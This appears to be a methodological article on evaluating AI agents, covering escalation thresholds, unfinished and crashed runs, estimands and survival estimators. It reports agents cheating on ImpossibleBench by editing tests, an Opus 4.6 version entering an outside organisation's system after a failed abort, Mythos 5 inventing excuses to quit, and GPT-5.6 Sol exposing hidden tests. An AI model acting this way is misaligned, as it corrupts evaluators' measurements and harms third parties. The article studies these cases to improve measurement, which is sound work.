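Qwen3.5-9B needed both changes, while either one alone helped GPT-5-mini. Even with both, Qwen3.5-9B made the wrong choice in about one case in five and GPT-5-mini in about one in eight. This is disappointing, because the prompt contained the two numbers they needed. The conditions with more reasoning used 50 scenarios per setting instead of 250, so their results are less precise.

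Training Qwen3.5-9B worked better. The researchers used examples that read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. The trained model made almost no mistakes, even on the film ratings, which weren't in its training data. But without the hint it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and at a cost ratio of 4 it chose correctly in only 48 to 68% of cases. It had learned to calculate when to escalate but not to estimate its own accuracy, and agents rarely have anyone to give them that figure.

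The study tests single yes-or-no decisions with known penalties, so its thresholds may not carry over to long runs. An agent that is 95% sure of every step stays well above a 75% threshold. But if the job takes twenty such steps, one mistake spoils it, and mistakes are independent, its chance of success is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the same threshold applied to the whole job, the agent should have handed it over at the start. The two-way choice also leaves out other options, such as looking up one more fact before deciding, which often carries a smaller penalty than either a handover or an error.

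### Giving the agent a way to flag a task

An escalation threshold is useful only if the agent has a way to hand the task over. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested what happens when agents can do so. It uses coding tasks from SWE-bench, with the tests changed to contradict the instructions. In one version, Conflicting-SWEbench, the tests also contradict each other, for instance by requiring two different results from the same call. An agent can pass only by cheating, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognises them, so the pass rate measures cheating and the ideal is 0%.

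The instructions already told agents to stop and explain the problem if the tests were flawed. But the harness returned the test results after every failed submission and kept the run going, so stopping had no effect. The researchers then added a phrase that agents could use to flag the task for a person and end the run immediately. GPT-5's cheating rate on Conflicting-SWEbench fell from 54% to 9%, and the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

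These are large effects for a single extra option, but the totals don't show how many runs ended in a flag. With one run on each of the test set's 349 tasks, GPT-5 cheated on about 188 tasks before the change and 31 afterwards. The two invented breakdowns below fit this result equally well.

| | Cheated | Flagged the task | Failed without cheating or flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly flags | 31 | 318 | 0 |
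| Mostly honest failures | 31 | 60 | 258 |

If the results looked like the upper row, the option would have replaced cheating with handovers, and a person would have 318 messages to deal with. If they looked like the lower row, most of the improvement would have another cause. For instance, the new instruction might have made GPT-5 more suspicious of the tests, so it submitted honest code that failed them. Bouke likewise objects that adding an option can change everything an agent does, so a lower cheating rate doesn't show how often the agent stopped.

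The number of needless flags is also unclear. Zhong and colleagues report that the option reduced performance on the original, solvable tasks only slightly, so agents can't have flagged many tasks that they would otherwise have passed. But flags on solvable tasks that agents would have failed anyway don't change the pass rate, and they still take up someone's time. Publishing the number of flags on both sets of tasks, which the harness already has, would answer both questions.

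### Stops that had no effect

A log needs separate entries for attempted and honoured stops. The clearest example of why is the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 whose abort command did nothing. According to Anthropic's September 2026 account, the model had accidentally made its own target unreachable, so it could no longer complete the exercise. When the abort command failed, it looked for other routes and eventually entered an outside organisation's system that wasn't part of the exercise. The session ended when the model ran out of tokens.

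Under the first-event rule, the run's end state is an out-of-scope effect, because the effect was real and the harness never carried out a stop. That label is correct, but the log should also show that there were eight attempted stops and that none was carried out.

Bouke's formulas include this distinction, using *q* for the probability that an agent attempts to stop at a given step and *g* for the probability that it stops there. The two are equal only if every attempt works. If the stop command is broken, *g* is zero however often the agent tries, so an evaluator who sees only completed stops would blame the agent for a fault in the harness.

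How much credit the attempts deserve is debatable. Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than about three others, largely because the model tried to stop. That seems reasonable, since a working command would probably have ended the run before any harm. But the broken command didn't force the model to do anything out of scope. It could have used its remaining tokens to repeat that the task was impossible. The model also raised the possibility that the systems it was dealing with were unrelated to the exercise in only 1% of its recorded reasoning steps.

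Models also sometimes try to stop just to avoid hard work. Anthropic searched the training runs of Mythos 5 for cases in which the model argued its way around a constraint. In 18.6% of the cases it found, the model had made up an excuse to give up. An attempt to stop is therefore evidence of good judgement only if the evaluator has also labelled the task as one where there was a reason to stop.

For each attempt, the log should record the step, the command or message, whether the harness ended the run, and what the agent did next. For a handover, it should also record whether the recipient accepted it, because the message may have gone to an inbox that nobody reads. Few reports contain any of this. Of the 22 incident reports that Bouke examined, only the one about Opus 4.6 shows whether the agent had a way to stop, and it does so because the command failed.

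For A and B, a finish, decline or handover command determines the label only if the harness executes it. If the harness doesn't execute the command and the run reaches its limit, the evaluator shouldn't count the result against the agent.

### Successes that needed help

Human help can also be hidden in an agent's successes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers use coding agents. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes over six months involved at least one human intervention. These successes are assisted completions, because the agent didn't do all of the work alone.

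Suppose agents succeed on 60 of 100 such tasks, and people intervene in 33 of those successes. The success rate is 60%, but the rate of unassisted success is 27%. If no help had been available, the success rate could have been anywhere from 27% to 60%, because some of the 33 might have succeeded anyway. This range assumes that interventions never did any harm. To narrow it, the evaluator would have to withhold help on a random subset of the tasks.

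OpenAI's figure comes from everyday work, which makes it realistic but hard to compare with a test result. Researchers can step in whenever they like, so the share of assisted successes depends on their patience as well as on the agents. Another model judged whether each task had succeeded, and the analysis left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. The share covers only successes, so it doesn't reflect the time people spent helping with tasks that still failed.

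Evaluators should record the minutes of human help in each run, including failed runs, because they are more informative than the number of interventions. A one-line correction and an afternoon of debugging can each count as one intervention. If a person could do a task in six hours, an agent that needs twenty minutes of help saves most of a working day. An agent that needs five and a half hours of help, including the time to check its work, saves almost nothing, and handing the task to a person at the start would have been nearly as good.

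In a planned evaluation, a fixed rule for when people may help keeps the comparison fair. The evaluator of A and B lets the user answer clarifying questions but allows no repairs during a run, so all 60 verified completions of each agent are its own work. If the evaluator had let people step in, the same rule would have to apply to both agents, or the one with the more attentive helper would appear better. Such a rule could let a person help only when the agent asks, and for no more than ten minutes per run.

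## Handling unfinished, broken and disqualified runs

Each agent's 60 verified completions are settled, but six of A's runs and ten of B's hit the 50-step limit. How these sixteen runs should count depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An evaluation's estimand is the exact quantity it sets out to estimate, including how interrupted runs count. An evaluator who doesn't choose an estimand still has to decide how to treat the sixteen runs, and that decision determines what the published figure measures.

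### Choosing the question first

These runs are enough to measure how often each agent succeeds within 50 steps. Every run had 50 steps available, so we can count a run that hit the limit as unsuccessful without guessing whether it would have succeeded later. Both agents score 60% on this measure.

The evaluator can't fully determine how often the agent would eventually succeed, because the only thing known about the sixteen runs is that the agent hadn't succeeded by step 50. Statisticians call such runs censored.

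A fixed limit suits work with a real deadline and comparisons in which every agent should have equal resources. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens when it estimates the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. It describes the limit as relatively low but keeps it so that it can compare models.

Capability estimates are meant to measure what an agent can do, but a limit on the run can make them too low. If a model's score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is only a lower bound, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. Runs still need some limit, so in practice the evaluator sets a much larger one, such as 500 steps, and should state it.

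Unfinished runs are a reason for caution in a risk estimate, because a well-funded attacker doesn't stop at the evaluator's limit. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could move it across a risk threshold.

Unfinished runs can also lead to an underestimate of harm. Within 50 steps, A had four out-of-scope effects and B had none. If the agents can run for longer in real use, any of the unfinished runs might have gone on to cause one. The possible rate is then 4 to 10% for A and 0 to 10% for B, so B's zero count is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

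### Counting the sixteen runs in three ways

| Treatment of unfinished runs | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 60/100 = 60% | 60/100 = 60% |
| Drop them | 60/94 = 63.8% | 60/90 = 66.7% |
| Give the range for eventual success | 60 to 66% | 60 to 68% |

The first row answers the question about 50 steps exactly. The last row answers the question about eventual success as far as the data allow, given that runs on infeasible tasks can't succeed. B's lead over A in eventual success could be anything from −6 to +8 points. (These ranges cover only the unknown endings. They leave out the luck involved in testing on 100 tasks.)

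Dropping the unfinished runs amounts to assuming that they would have passed as often as the finished ones did, which answers neither question. For B, that means 6.7 more successes from its ten unfinished runs, only eight of which could have succeeded. The two agents have the same number of successes, and B moves ahead only because it left more runs unfinished. By this measure, an agent that passed ten easy tasks and never finished the other ninety would score 100%.

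The assumption is usually too generous, because hard tasks take longer. Suppose an agent attempts 50 short tasks and 50 long ones, with a limit of 50 steps per task. It finishes all the short tasks and passes 45. On the long ones, it passes 10, fails 10 and leaves 30 unfinished. With a limit of 100 steps, it would finish those 30 and pass 10 of them.

- With a limit of 100 steps, it passes 65 of 100 tasks.
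- With a limit of 50 steps and unfinished runs as failures, it scores 55%.
- With a limit of 50 steps and unfinished runs dropped, it scores 55/70, or 78.6%.

Dropping unfinished runs therefore makes the agent look better with half the steps than with all of them. The remaining runs are mostly on short tasks, so the score measures performance on an easier test.

Real tasks follow this pattern. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI found the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each of 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks. Tasks that take a person a minute required thousands of tokens, and those that take an hour required millions. A fixed token budget therefore runs out on the longest tasks first.

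The best way to narrow the range is to continue the unfinished runs. If the harness saved the state of all sixteen at step 50, the evaluator can give each another 50 steps. This takes at most 800 steps, and the evaluator will then know whether each run succeeded within 100 steps. The extension favours neither agent, because both get it and neither was told about the limit. The evaluator should still publish the result at 50 steps, as planned.

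### What happens when the budget grows

In cybersecurity, larger budgets turn cut-off runs into successes. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, gave recent models up to 50 million tokens or 1,000 turns per attempt. According to AISI, models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% between 10 and 100 million tokens on simulated networks, with no sign of levelling off.

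The token limit can greatly change a headline figure. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of cyber task that the best models complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours of human work to about 14 hours.

Elsewhere the effect ranges from large to negligible. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gave six models more tokens than published evaluations usually allow.

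| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

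The FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve tasks. The small gains on software are compatible with *More compute, more capability*, which reports that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 and 10 million tokens. The usual limits on those benchmarks are already 7.3 and 16 million tokens, so most of that rise happens before the usual limit. Whether unfinished runs matter depends on where the evaluator stopped on the curve of performance against tokens.

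These gains would probably be smaller under the rules for A and B. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit again after a wrong answer and counted a run as solved if any submission was correct. On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmitting raised the solve rate by 14.4 points on average. For A and B, the first submission ends the run, so a larger budget doesn't help after a wrong answer.

More budget also often doesn't help a run that has already gone wrong. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, compared an attacking benchmark with a defensive one. Success rose with budget on the attacking tasks, but on the defensive tasks, which involve searching logs for traces of an intrusion, agents often used the extra budget to run more searches after they had already missed the decisive field.

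Irregular suggests using the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, to help decide when to stop paying. Suppose twenty attempts at $2 each produce two successes, or $20 per success. Raising the budget to $5 per attempt produces eight successes at $12.50 each, and raising it to $10 produces nine at about $22 each. An evaluator interested in the agent's commercial value can stop at $5 per attempt, but one who wants to know whether it can do something dangerous should pay for the $10 attempts, because they produce an additional success.

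### Stopping the runs that look stuck

Unlike a limit fixed in advance, an operator who ends the runs that look stuck biases the results, and the error can be large.

Suppose 60 of an agent's 100 runs have ended by step 25, 45 of them successfully. Of the 40 still going, 20 look promising, and 15 of those would pass. The other 20 look stuck, and 4 of those would pass. If all 40 ran to the end, the agent would have 45 + 15 + 4 = 64 successes.

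Now the operator ends the 20 stuck runs, and 15 of the remaining 20 pass. If the evaluator assumes that the stopped runs would have passed at the same rate, the estimate is 45 + 15 + 15 = 75. Counting them as failures gives 60, and the evaluator cannot recover the figure of 64 from the data.

A power cut that ended 20 of the 40 runs at random would distort the result much less. The surviving runs would include about ten of each kind, and on average 9.5 would pass. Assuming the lost runs would have passed at the same rate gives 45 + 9.5 + 9.5 = 64, which is correct. Statisticians would call the operator's stops informative, because the fact that a run was stopped is evidence about how it would have ended.

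Software can make informative stops too. McFadyen and colleagues used a guard that ended a run when a language model judged three submissions in a row to be equivalent. On SWE-Bench Pro, with the model told after each submission whether it was right, the runs ended as follows:

- 68.7% with a correct answer
- 31.0% because the guard stopped them
- 0.3% because the tokens ran out

If only the last group counts as censored, the success rate with unlimited tokens is between 68.7 and 69.0%. If runs stopped by the guard also count as censored, the upper end rises to 100%. The true rate is probably close to the lower end, since a model that repeats an answer already shown to be wrong is unlikely to succeed. But the guard also kept nearly all the unsolved runs from using their larger budget, which may partly explain why the extra 14 million tokens helped so little. McFadyen and colleagues warn that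 the guard may be stricter on some benchmarks than on others.

Even a fixed limit can cause informative stops if the evaluator analyses the runs in a different unit. Suppose each run may use 200,000 tokens, but the evaluator plots success by step. Runs with long replies stop after fewer steps, and an agent may well write longer replies when it is struggling. The runs that drop out at step 20 may therefore be ones where the agent was struggling more than in the runs that continue. The evaluator can avoid this by analysing the results in the same unit as the limit, which here is tokens.

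An operator who has to save money can let a random quarter of the stuck-looking runs continue. In the example, that is five runs, of which one would pass on average. Each of the five represents four runs, so one pass gives an estimate of four successes among the 20 stuck-looking runs and 64 successes overall. The estimate is imprecise but unbiased.

If the operator stops runs because they look dangerous, nobody should let a quarter of them continue. It makes more sense to treat the monitor as part of the system and measure how often the agent succeeds under supervision. A stopped run then counts as unsuccessful, and the end state "other" already separates it from the rest.

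### Results that arrive after the agent has stopped

Sometimes the agent finishes but checking the result takes days. A coding agent often ends with a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainers can merge into the code or close without merging. Until they decide, the run is neither a verified completion nor a wrong one.

GitHub's *Outcomes*, a guide to measuring what automated workflows achieve, classifies results as accepted, rejected or pending, with further states for results that nobody can verify. An open pull request stays pending even if a reviewer has approved it. GitHub describes each evaluation as a snapshot and advises repeating it while results are pending.

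A ranking can reverse depending on how pending results are counted. In *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026) sorted 8,106 fix-related pull requests by AI agents. Maintainers had merged 65.0% and closed 26.1% without merging, and 8.9% were still open. The last three columns of the table below are calculated from their counts.

| Agent | Merged | Closed | Open | Merged, share of all | Merged, share of decided | Share if all open ones merge |
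|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 3,539 | 616 | 183 | 81.6% | 85.2% | 85.8% |
| Cursor | 281 | 84 | 46 | 68.4% | 77.0% | 79.6% |
| Claude Code | 66 | 25 | 24 | 57.4% | 72.5% | 78.3% |
| Devin | 536 | 675 | 38 | 42.9% | 44.3% | 46.0% |
| GitHub Copilot | 845 | 713 | 435 | 42.4% | 54.2% | 64.2% |

Copilot's merge rate is half a point below Devin's if open pull requests count as unmerged and ten points above it if they are dropped. Some studies routinely drop them. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) uses only closed pull requests, which is reasonable for studying why maintainers reject them, but its shares of merged and rejected requests shouldn't be read as success rates.

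An open pull request may be new or neglected. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, found that the median time to a decision was under an hour for Codex, 9 hours for Devin and 13 hours for Copilot, though the averages were much longer. A Codex request that has been open for a month is therefore unusual, and probably less likely to be merged than one opened this morning.

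A fixed observation period deals with most of this. The evaluator measures the share of pull requests that maintainers merge within, say, 30 days, and excludes every request less than 30 days old, even if it has already been merged. Excluding only the recent requests that are still open would keep quick successes in the sample but omit slower ones.

A closed pull request isn't necessarily bad work either. Alam and colleagues read 326 of the closed requests. In 22.1% of cases another pull request had already solved the problem, and in 9.2% the project had automatically closed the request for inactivity. Failed tests, wrong or incomplete fixes, and build or deployment failures together account for only about 39%. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites other researchers who found a similar figure, with clear agent failure in 35.7% of rejected requests. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises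 a third study, in which abandonment by reviewers was among the main reasons for rejection.

The mix differs greatly between agents. In the sample Alam and colleagues read, 50 of Codex's 91 closed requests had failed tests, while 27 of Devin's 50 were closed for inactivity.

An evaluator should therefore run independent tests to learn whether the code works, and wait for the maintainers only to learn whether anyone will use it.

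### Crashes and reruns

An invalid run says nothing about the agent, so counting it as a failure is unfair. It doesn't follow that dropping it is fair.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that when Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, up to 6% of tasks failed because of errors in the test infrastructure. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system treated this amount as a hard limit and shut down any run that exceeded it, even briefly.

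The company then tested one model under six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit at all.

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Success compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly as recommended | 5.8% | – |
| Three times as much | 2.1% | No clear difference |
| Unlimited | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Switching from the first setting to the second removed nearly two thirds of the errors but made no clear difference to the success rate, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Dropping those runs would have inflated the score. For example, if an agent passes 50 of 100 runs and six others crash, dropping the six gives a score of 53.2%, although the true figure may be barely above 50%.

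Between three times the recommended resources and no limit, success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6. The extra memory was now letting the model use approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages, rather than preventing accidents.

Memory is partly a budget, so if an agent loads a huge package and exceeds the maximum the evaluator set for every agent, the run has exhausted its budget and is unfinished. The run is invalid if the machine fails because of a momentary spike or another user's job. Anthropic recommends setting the guaranteed memory and the maximum separately, with enough room between them to absorb spikes but not enough to raise the score.

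Crashes also hit long runs more often. If a server has a 0.2% chance of failing at each step, it interrupts 2% of ten-step runs but 9.5% of fifty-step runs. Dropping invalid runs therefore removes hard tasks, just as dropping unfinished ones does. Rerunning invalid runs is better because it keeps their tasks in the test.

Reruns bias the score upward if the evaluator only looks for problems in failed runs. Suppose an agent passes 50 of 100 runs. The evaluator finds a slow server or a failed download in ten of the failures and runs those again. Five pass, and the score is now 55%. But slow servers and failed downloads also happened in some of the successful runs, and the evaluator didn't rerun those, so none of them could become failures.

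McFadyen and colleagues repeated every run in which a single model call took more than 90 minutes, which keeps technical stalls out of the data. But if some calls take that long because the problem is hard, the rule replaces slow attempts with faster ones.

Reruns are routine in large evaluations. METR makes six runs per task, or around 1,000 per model. In theory this takes a day, but with broken infrastructure, faulty tasks and checks of the results it usually takes one to two weeks. The evaluator of A and B therefore writes down these rules beforehand:

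- Whoever decides that a run is invalid sees the harness log up to the crash, but not the agent's name or the result of the check.
- The new run starts from the saved copy with all 50 steps. The first valid result counts, whether or not it is better.
- If a task itself turns out to be faulty, the evaluator repairs it and both agents attempt it again, including an agent that had already passed.
- If a task still produces no valid run after three attempts, it becomes part of the range for that agent, as a possible success or failure.
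- The report gives the number of invalid runs for each agent.

The last rule matters because agents can cause crashes. If one agent had twelve invalid runs and the other had one on the same tasks and machines, the difference would probably not be due to chance. A and B had no invalid runs, so the rules were never used.

Some noise remains even without crashes. Anthropic noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, although it hasn't measured this properly. Alternating runs of A and B over the same period spreads such effects across both and requires no extra runs. Anthropic also advises being sceptical of leaderboard leads of less than 3 points unless the setups match.

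### Names for the choices

Clinical trials have had these problems for much longer than AI evaluations. Patients stop taking a drug, switch to another or die, and statisticians have to decide what such a patient's result means. Drug regulators have agreed on a guideline for this, ICH E9(R1), which defines an intercurrent event as something that happens after treatment begins and affects what the measurements mean or whether they exist.

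The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E9 (R1) addendum on estimands and sensitivity analysis in clinical trials* (2020) distinguishes a cancer patient who switches treatments from one whose outcome is unknown because the trial has ended. The research question must specify how to treat the switch, while the unknown outcome is missing data. When the question is whether an agent eventually succeeds, a run stopped at step 50 is like the patient whose trial ended.

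The FDA's edition of the guideline describes five strategies for intercurrent events. The examples for agents are additions.

| Strategy | In a drug trial | In an agent evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the outcome whether or not the patient took extra medicine | Use the check's result whether or not the user answered a question |
| Composite variable | Stopping because of side effects counts as an unsuccessful treatment | A stop by the monitor counts as an unsuccessful run |
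| Hypothetical | Estimate the outcome if no extra medicine had been available | Estimate the result if the server hadn't crashed |
| While on treatment | Measure symptoms up to the patient's death | Count the milestones reached before the crash |
| Principal stratum | Look only at patients who would tolerate the drug | Look only at tasks on which neither agent would hit the limit |

An evaluation can use different strategies for different events. For A and B, clarifying questions fall under the treatment policy strategy, stops by a monitor under the composite strategy, and crashes under the hypothetical strategy, with the rerun used in place of the run that would have happened without the crash.

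Milestone counts give little indication of an agent's skill at stages it doesn't reach. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on industrial equipment, the model failed because it got stuck in the ordinary office network that came first and never reached the equipment.

A principal stratum analysis compares the agents only on tasks where neither would hit the limit, which is different from dropping the unfinished runs. The FDA warns against comparing patients who had an event on one treatment with those who had it on the other, because they are often different kinds of patients. Dropping A's six unfinished runs and B's ten creates a similar problem, because it leaves A with 94 tasks and B with a different set of 90. Unlike doctors, evaluators can have every agent attempt every task several times, so they can find the tasks on which neither agent hits the limit in, say,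 five runs each, and compare the agents on those. The result applies only to tasks of that kind, which will mostly be the shorter ones.

EIWG (2025), a working group on estimands, reports that some statisticians think the treatment policy strategy can cover events nobody foresaw, whereas the other strategies require naming the event in advance. This suggests a sensible default for agent evaluations. If something odd happens that the plan doesn't mention, the result of the check stands, and the evaluator describes the event next to it. Otherwise, evaluators could use any surprise as a reason to exclude an inconvenient run.

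### Three time horizons for one model

Choosing a strategy is hardest when the model cheats. In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counted a run as cheating if the model improved its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden method. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

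METR calculated the model's time horizon, here the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The highest is far outside the range its tasks can measure, as METR regards anything above 16 hours as unreliable. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day. Discarding the cheating runs left several of the long, informative tasks with no data, which made the interval very wide. The standard figure depends on which runs METR's reviewers recognised as cheating, and METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks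 also affects how often a model cheats.

The way METR calculates a horizon makes the differences so extreme. It fits a curve for the chance of success at each task length and finds where the curve crosses 50%. In a simplified version, for a task that takes a person *t* minutes and a chance of success *p*,

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × log₂ *t*, so the horizon is 2^(*a*/*b*) minutes.

With *a* = 6 and *b* = 0.6, the model passes 66% of eight-hour tasks and its horizon is 2¹⁰ minutes, or 17 hours. If *b* falls to 0.4, it passes 92% of eight-hour tasks and its horizon is 2¹⁵ minutes, or 546 hours. A gain of 26 points on the longest tasks multiplies the horizon by 32, so relabelling a few cheating runs on long tasks can change the horizon greatly.

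A plain success rate is much less sensitive. If reviewers found that A had read a hidden answer file in five of its 60 verified completions, its rate would be 55% with those runs counted as failures, 57.9% with them excluded and 60% with them counted as successes. The label of a cheating run depends on what the agent did. Reading a forbidden file changes nothing but fails a check that covers the task's rules, so the run is a wrong completion. Rewriting the tests without permission is an out-of-scope effect.

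In the guideline's terms, counting cheating as failure is a composite strategy and counting it as success is treatment policy. Each measures something meaningful. The 11.3-hour figure estimates the length of tasks the model completes by the rules, given that it sometimes cheats. It probably underestimates what the model could do, because the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on without cheating. It could also be an overestimate if reviewers missed some of the cheating. Discarding runs with cheating, like dropping unfinished runs, selects tasks by what the model did on them.

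None of the three figures measures how GPT-5.6 Sol would do if it couldn't cheat, which is what most readers want to know. METR instead relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals in software and research tasks.

A direct answer would require closing the loopholes and rerunning those tasks for every model in the comparison. Even models that had passed a task without using its loophole would have to be rerun, because a repair can also make the task harder. The results would hold only until a model found another loophole, so reviewers would have to read the new runs as carefully as the old ones.

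## Estimating outcome rates when some runs are cut short

A and B's runs are easy to count because each one either ended or got all 50 steps. Often, though, evaluators observe some runs for longer than others, because a server fails during a batch, the money runs out before the last tasks are done, or last year's agent had 30 steps per task and this year's has 50. If a power cut stops a run at step 10, the run is good evidence about the first ten steps but no evidence about step 40. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients who leave a study early, uses each run for exactly as long as the evaluator observed it.

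### When plain shares are enough

If every run has the same horizon and only an end state can stop it earlier, success rates can be estimated by simple counting, even for shorter budgets. *EMPIRIC* (2026), a study of agents that plan for robots, reports the share of all runs that succeeded within each step budget. *CheckerBench* (2026), which tests agents that write bug-finding programs, uses the same logs to calculate success rates after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 minutes, with all 300 tasks in every denominator. These curves are retrospective because no agent was actually given the shorter budgets.

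The average number of steps is a poor substitute for such a curve. As *EMPIRIC* points out, a failed run can end early, so a low average doesn't show that an agent is efficient. For example, an agent that succeeds after 30 steps in half its runs and gives up after 2 steps in the rest averages 16 steps, so it looks faster than an agent that always succeeds after 25.

When the evaluator observed some runs for longer than others, counting outcomes is no longer enough and survival methods are needed. They are also needed for questions about timing, such as whether a run that has reached step 30 is still likely to succeed, and for comparing agents with different budgets. If one agent had 30 steps and the other 50, the evaluator can compare them only up to step 30. Cut-off runs are common enough to matter. In the experiments of Wiedmann and colleagues, 19.3% of runs used up their budget before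 submitting anything.

(Whether reaching a limit is censoring at all, or simply a failure, depends on the estimand. The methods below are for evaluators who have chosen to treat it as censoring.)

### Hazards and the two estimators

The risk set at step *t* consists of the runs that are still going and still under observation when the step begins. Call their number *n*ₜ. If *d*ⱼₜ of them reach end state *j* at that step, the estimated hazard of that end state is

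*λ*ⱼ(*t*) = *d*ⱼₜ / *n*ₜ.

The hazards of all end states add up to the total hazard *λ*(*t*), the chance that a run that reaches step *t* ends at that step. *Optimal designs for discrete-time survival models with competing risks* gives the same definitions for medical trials. A run that leaves observation after step 10 belongs to only the first ten risk sets.

The Kaplan-Meier estimator, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, gives the share of runs still going after step *t*. A run has to get through every step without ending, so the estimator multiplies the chances of doing so:

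*S*(*t*) = (1 − *λ*(1)) × (1 − *λ*(2)) × … × (1 − *λ*(*t*)).

The Aalen-Johansen estimator extends this to competing outcomes. To reach end state *j* at step *s*, a run must first survive the *s* − 1 steps before it. The cumulative incidence adds up these chances:

*F*ⱼ(*t*) = sum over *s* = 1, …, *t* of *S*(*s* − 1) × *d*ⱼₛ / *n*ₛ, with *S*(0) = 1.

The survival term has to include every end state. *Using Quadratic Programming to Reconstruct Data*, a paper on recovering data from published medical curves, stresses that the cumulative incidence of one event depends on the hazards of all the others.

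If no runs are cut short, the formula reduces to a simple proportion. Runs then leave the risk set only by reaching an end state, so *S*(*s* − 1) equals *n*ₛ/*n*₁. Each term becomes *n*ₛ/*n*₁ × *d*ⱼₛ/*n*ₛ = *d*ⱼₛ/*n*₁, and the sum is the number of runs that reached end state *j* divided by the number that started. For A and B, the cumulative incidence of verified completion by step 50 is therefore 60/100, the figure the evaluator already had.

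### Ten runs by hand

Ten runs start. At step 1, two complete and one abstains, and then two more are cut short because a machine fails. At step 2, one of the remaining five completes and one abstains. At step 3, one of the remaining three completes, and the other two are still running when the evaluation ends.

| Step | Runs at risk | Complete | Abstain | Hazard of completion | Hazard of abstention | Still running afterwards |
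|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.42 × 0.67 = 0.28 |

The cumulative incidence of completion is 1 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.20 + 0.42 × 0.33 = 0.20 + 0.14 + 0.14 = 0.48. For abstention it is 0.10 + 0.14 = 0.24. These two incidences and the 0.28 still running sum to 1.

The 0.48 can be checked by working out how much the two lost runs contribute. Both were still going after step 1. Among runs in that position, 20% complete at step 2 and 60% continue past it. A third of that 60% complete at step 3, which brings the total to 40%. The two lost runs therefore count as 0.8 of a completion between them, and adding the four real completions gives 4.8 out of 10.

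Inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting gives the same result. Seven runs were still going after step 1 and five of them stayed under observation, so each of the five stands for 7/5 = 1.4 runs. The completions at steps 2 and 3 count as 1.4 each, and the total is again 2 + 1.4 + 1.4 = 4.8.

Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026), in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, use such weights to predict, before each task, an upper bound on the number of interactions an agent will need to succeed. Checking the bound means letting the run continue that far, which takes too many resources to do every time. Counting every cut-off run as a miss would make the bounds much too high, and ignoring those runs would make them too low. The researchers therefore choose at random which runs to continue, and weight the misses they find. A miss in a run that had a one-in-four chance of continuing counts as four misses.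 Every run needs some chance of continuing, and very small chances produce huge weights and unstable estimates.

### Three shortcuts and their errors

| Method | Calculation | Completion by step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Aalen-Johansen | 4.8/10 | 0.48 |
| Raw share | 4/10 | 0.40 |
| Drop runs with no end state | 4/6 | 0.67 |
| One minus Kaplan-Meier, abstentions as censored | 1 − 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.67 | 0.57 |

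The raw share is too low because it counts the two runs lost to machine failure as if neither would have completed.

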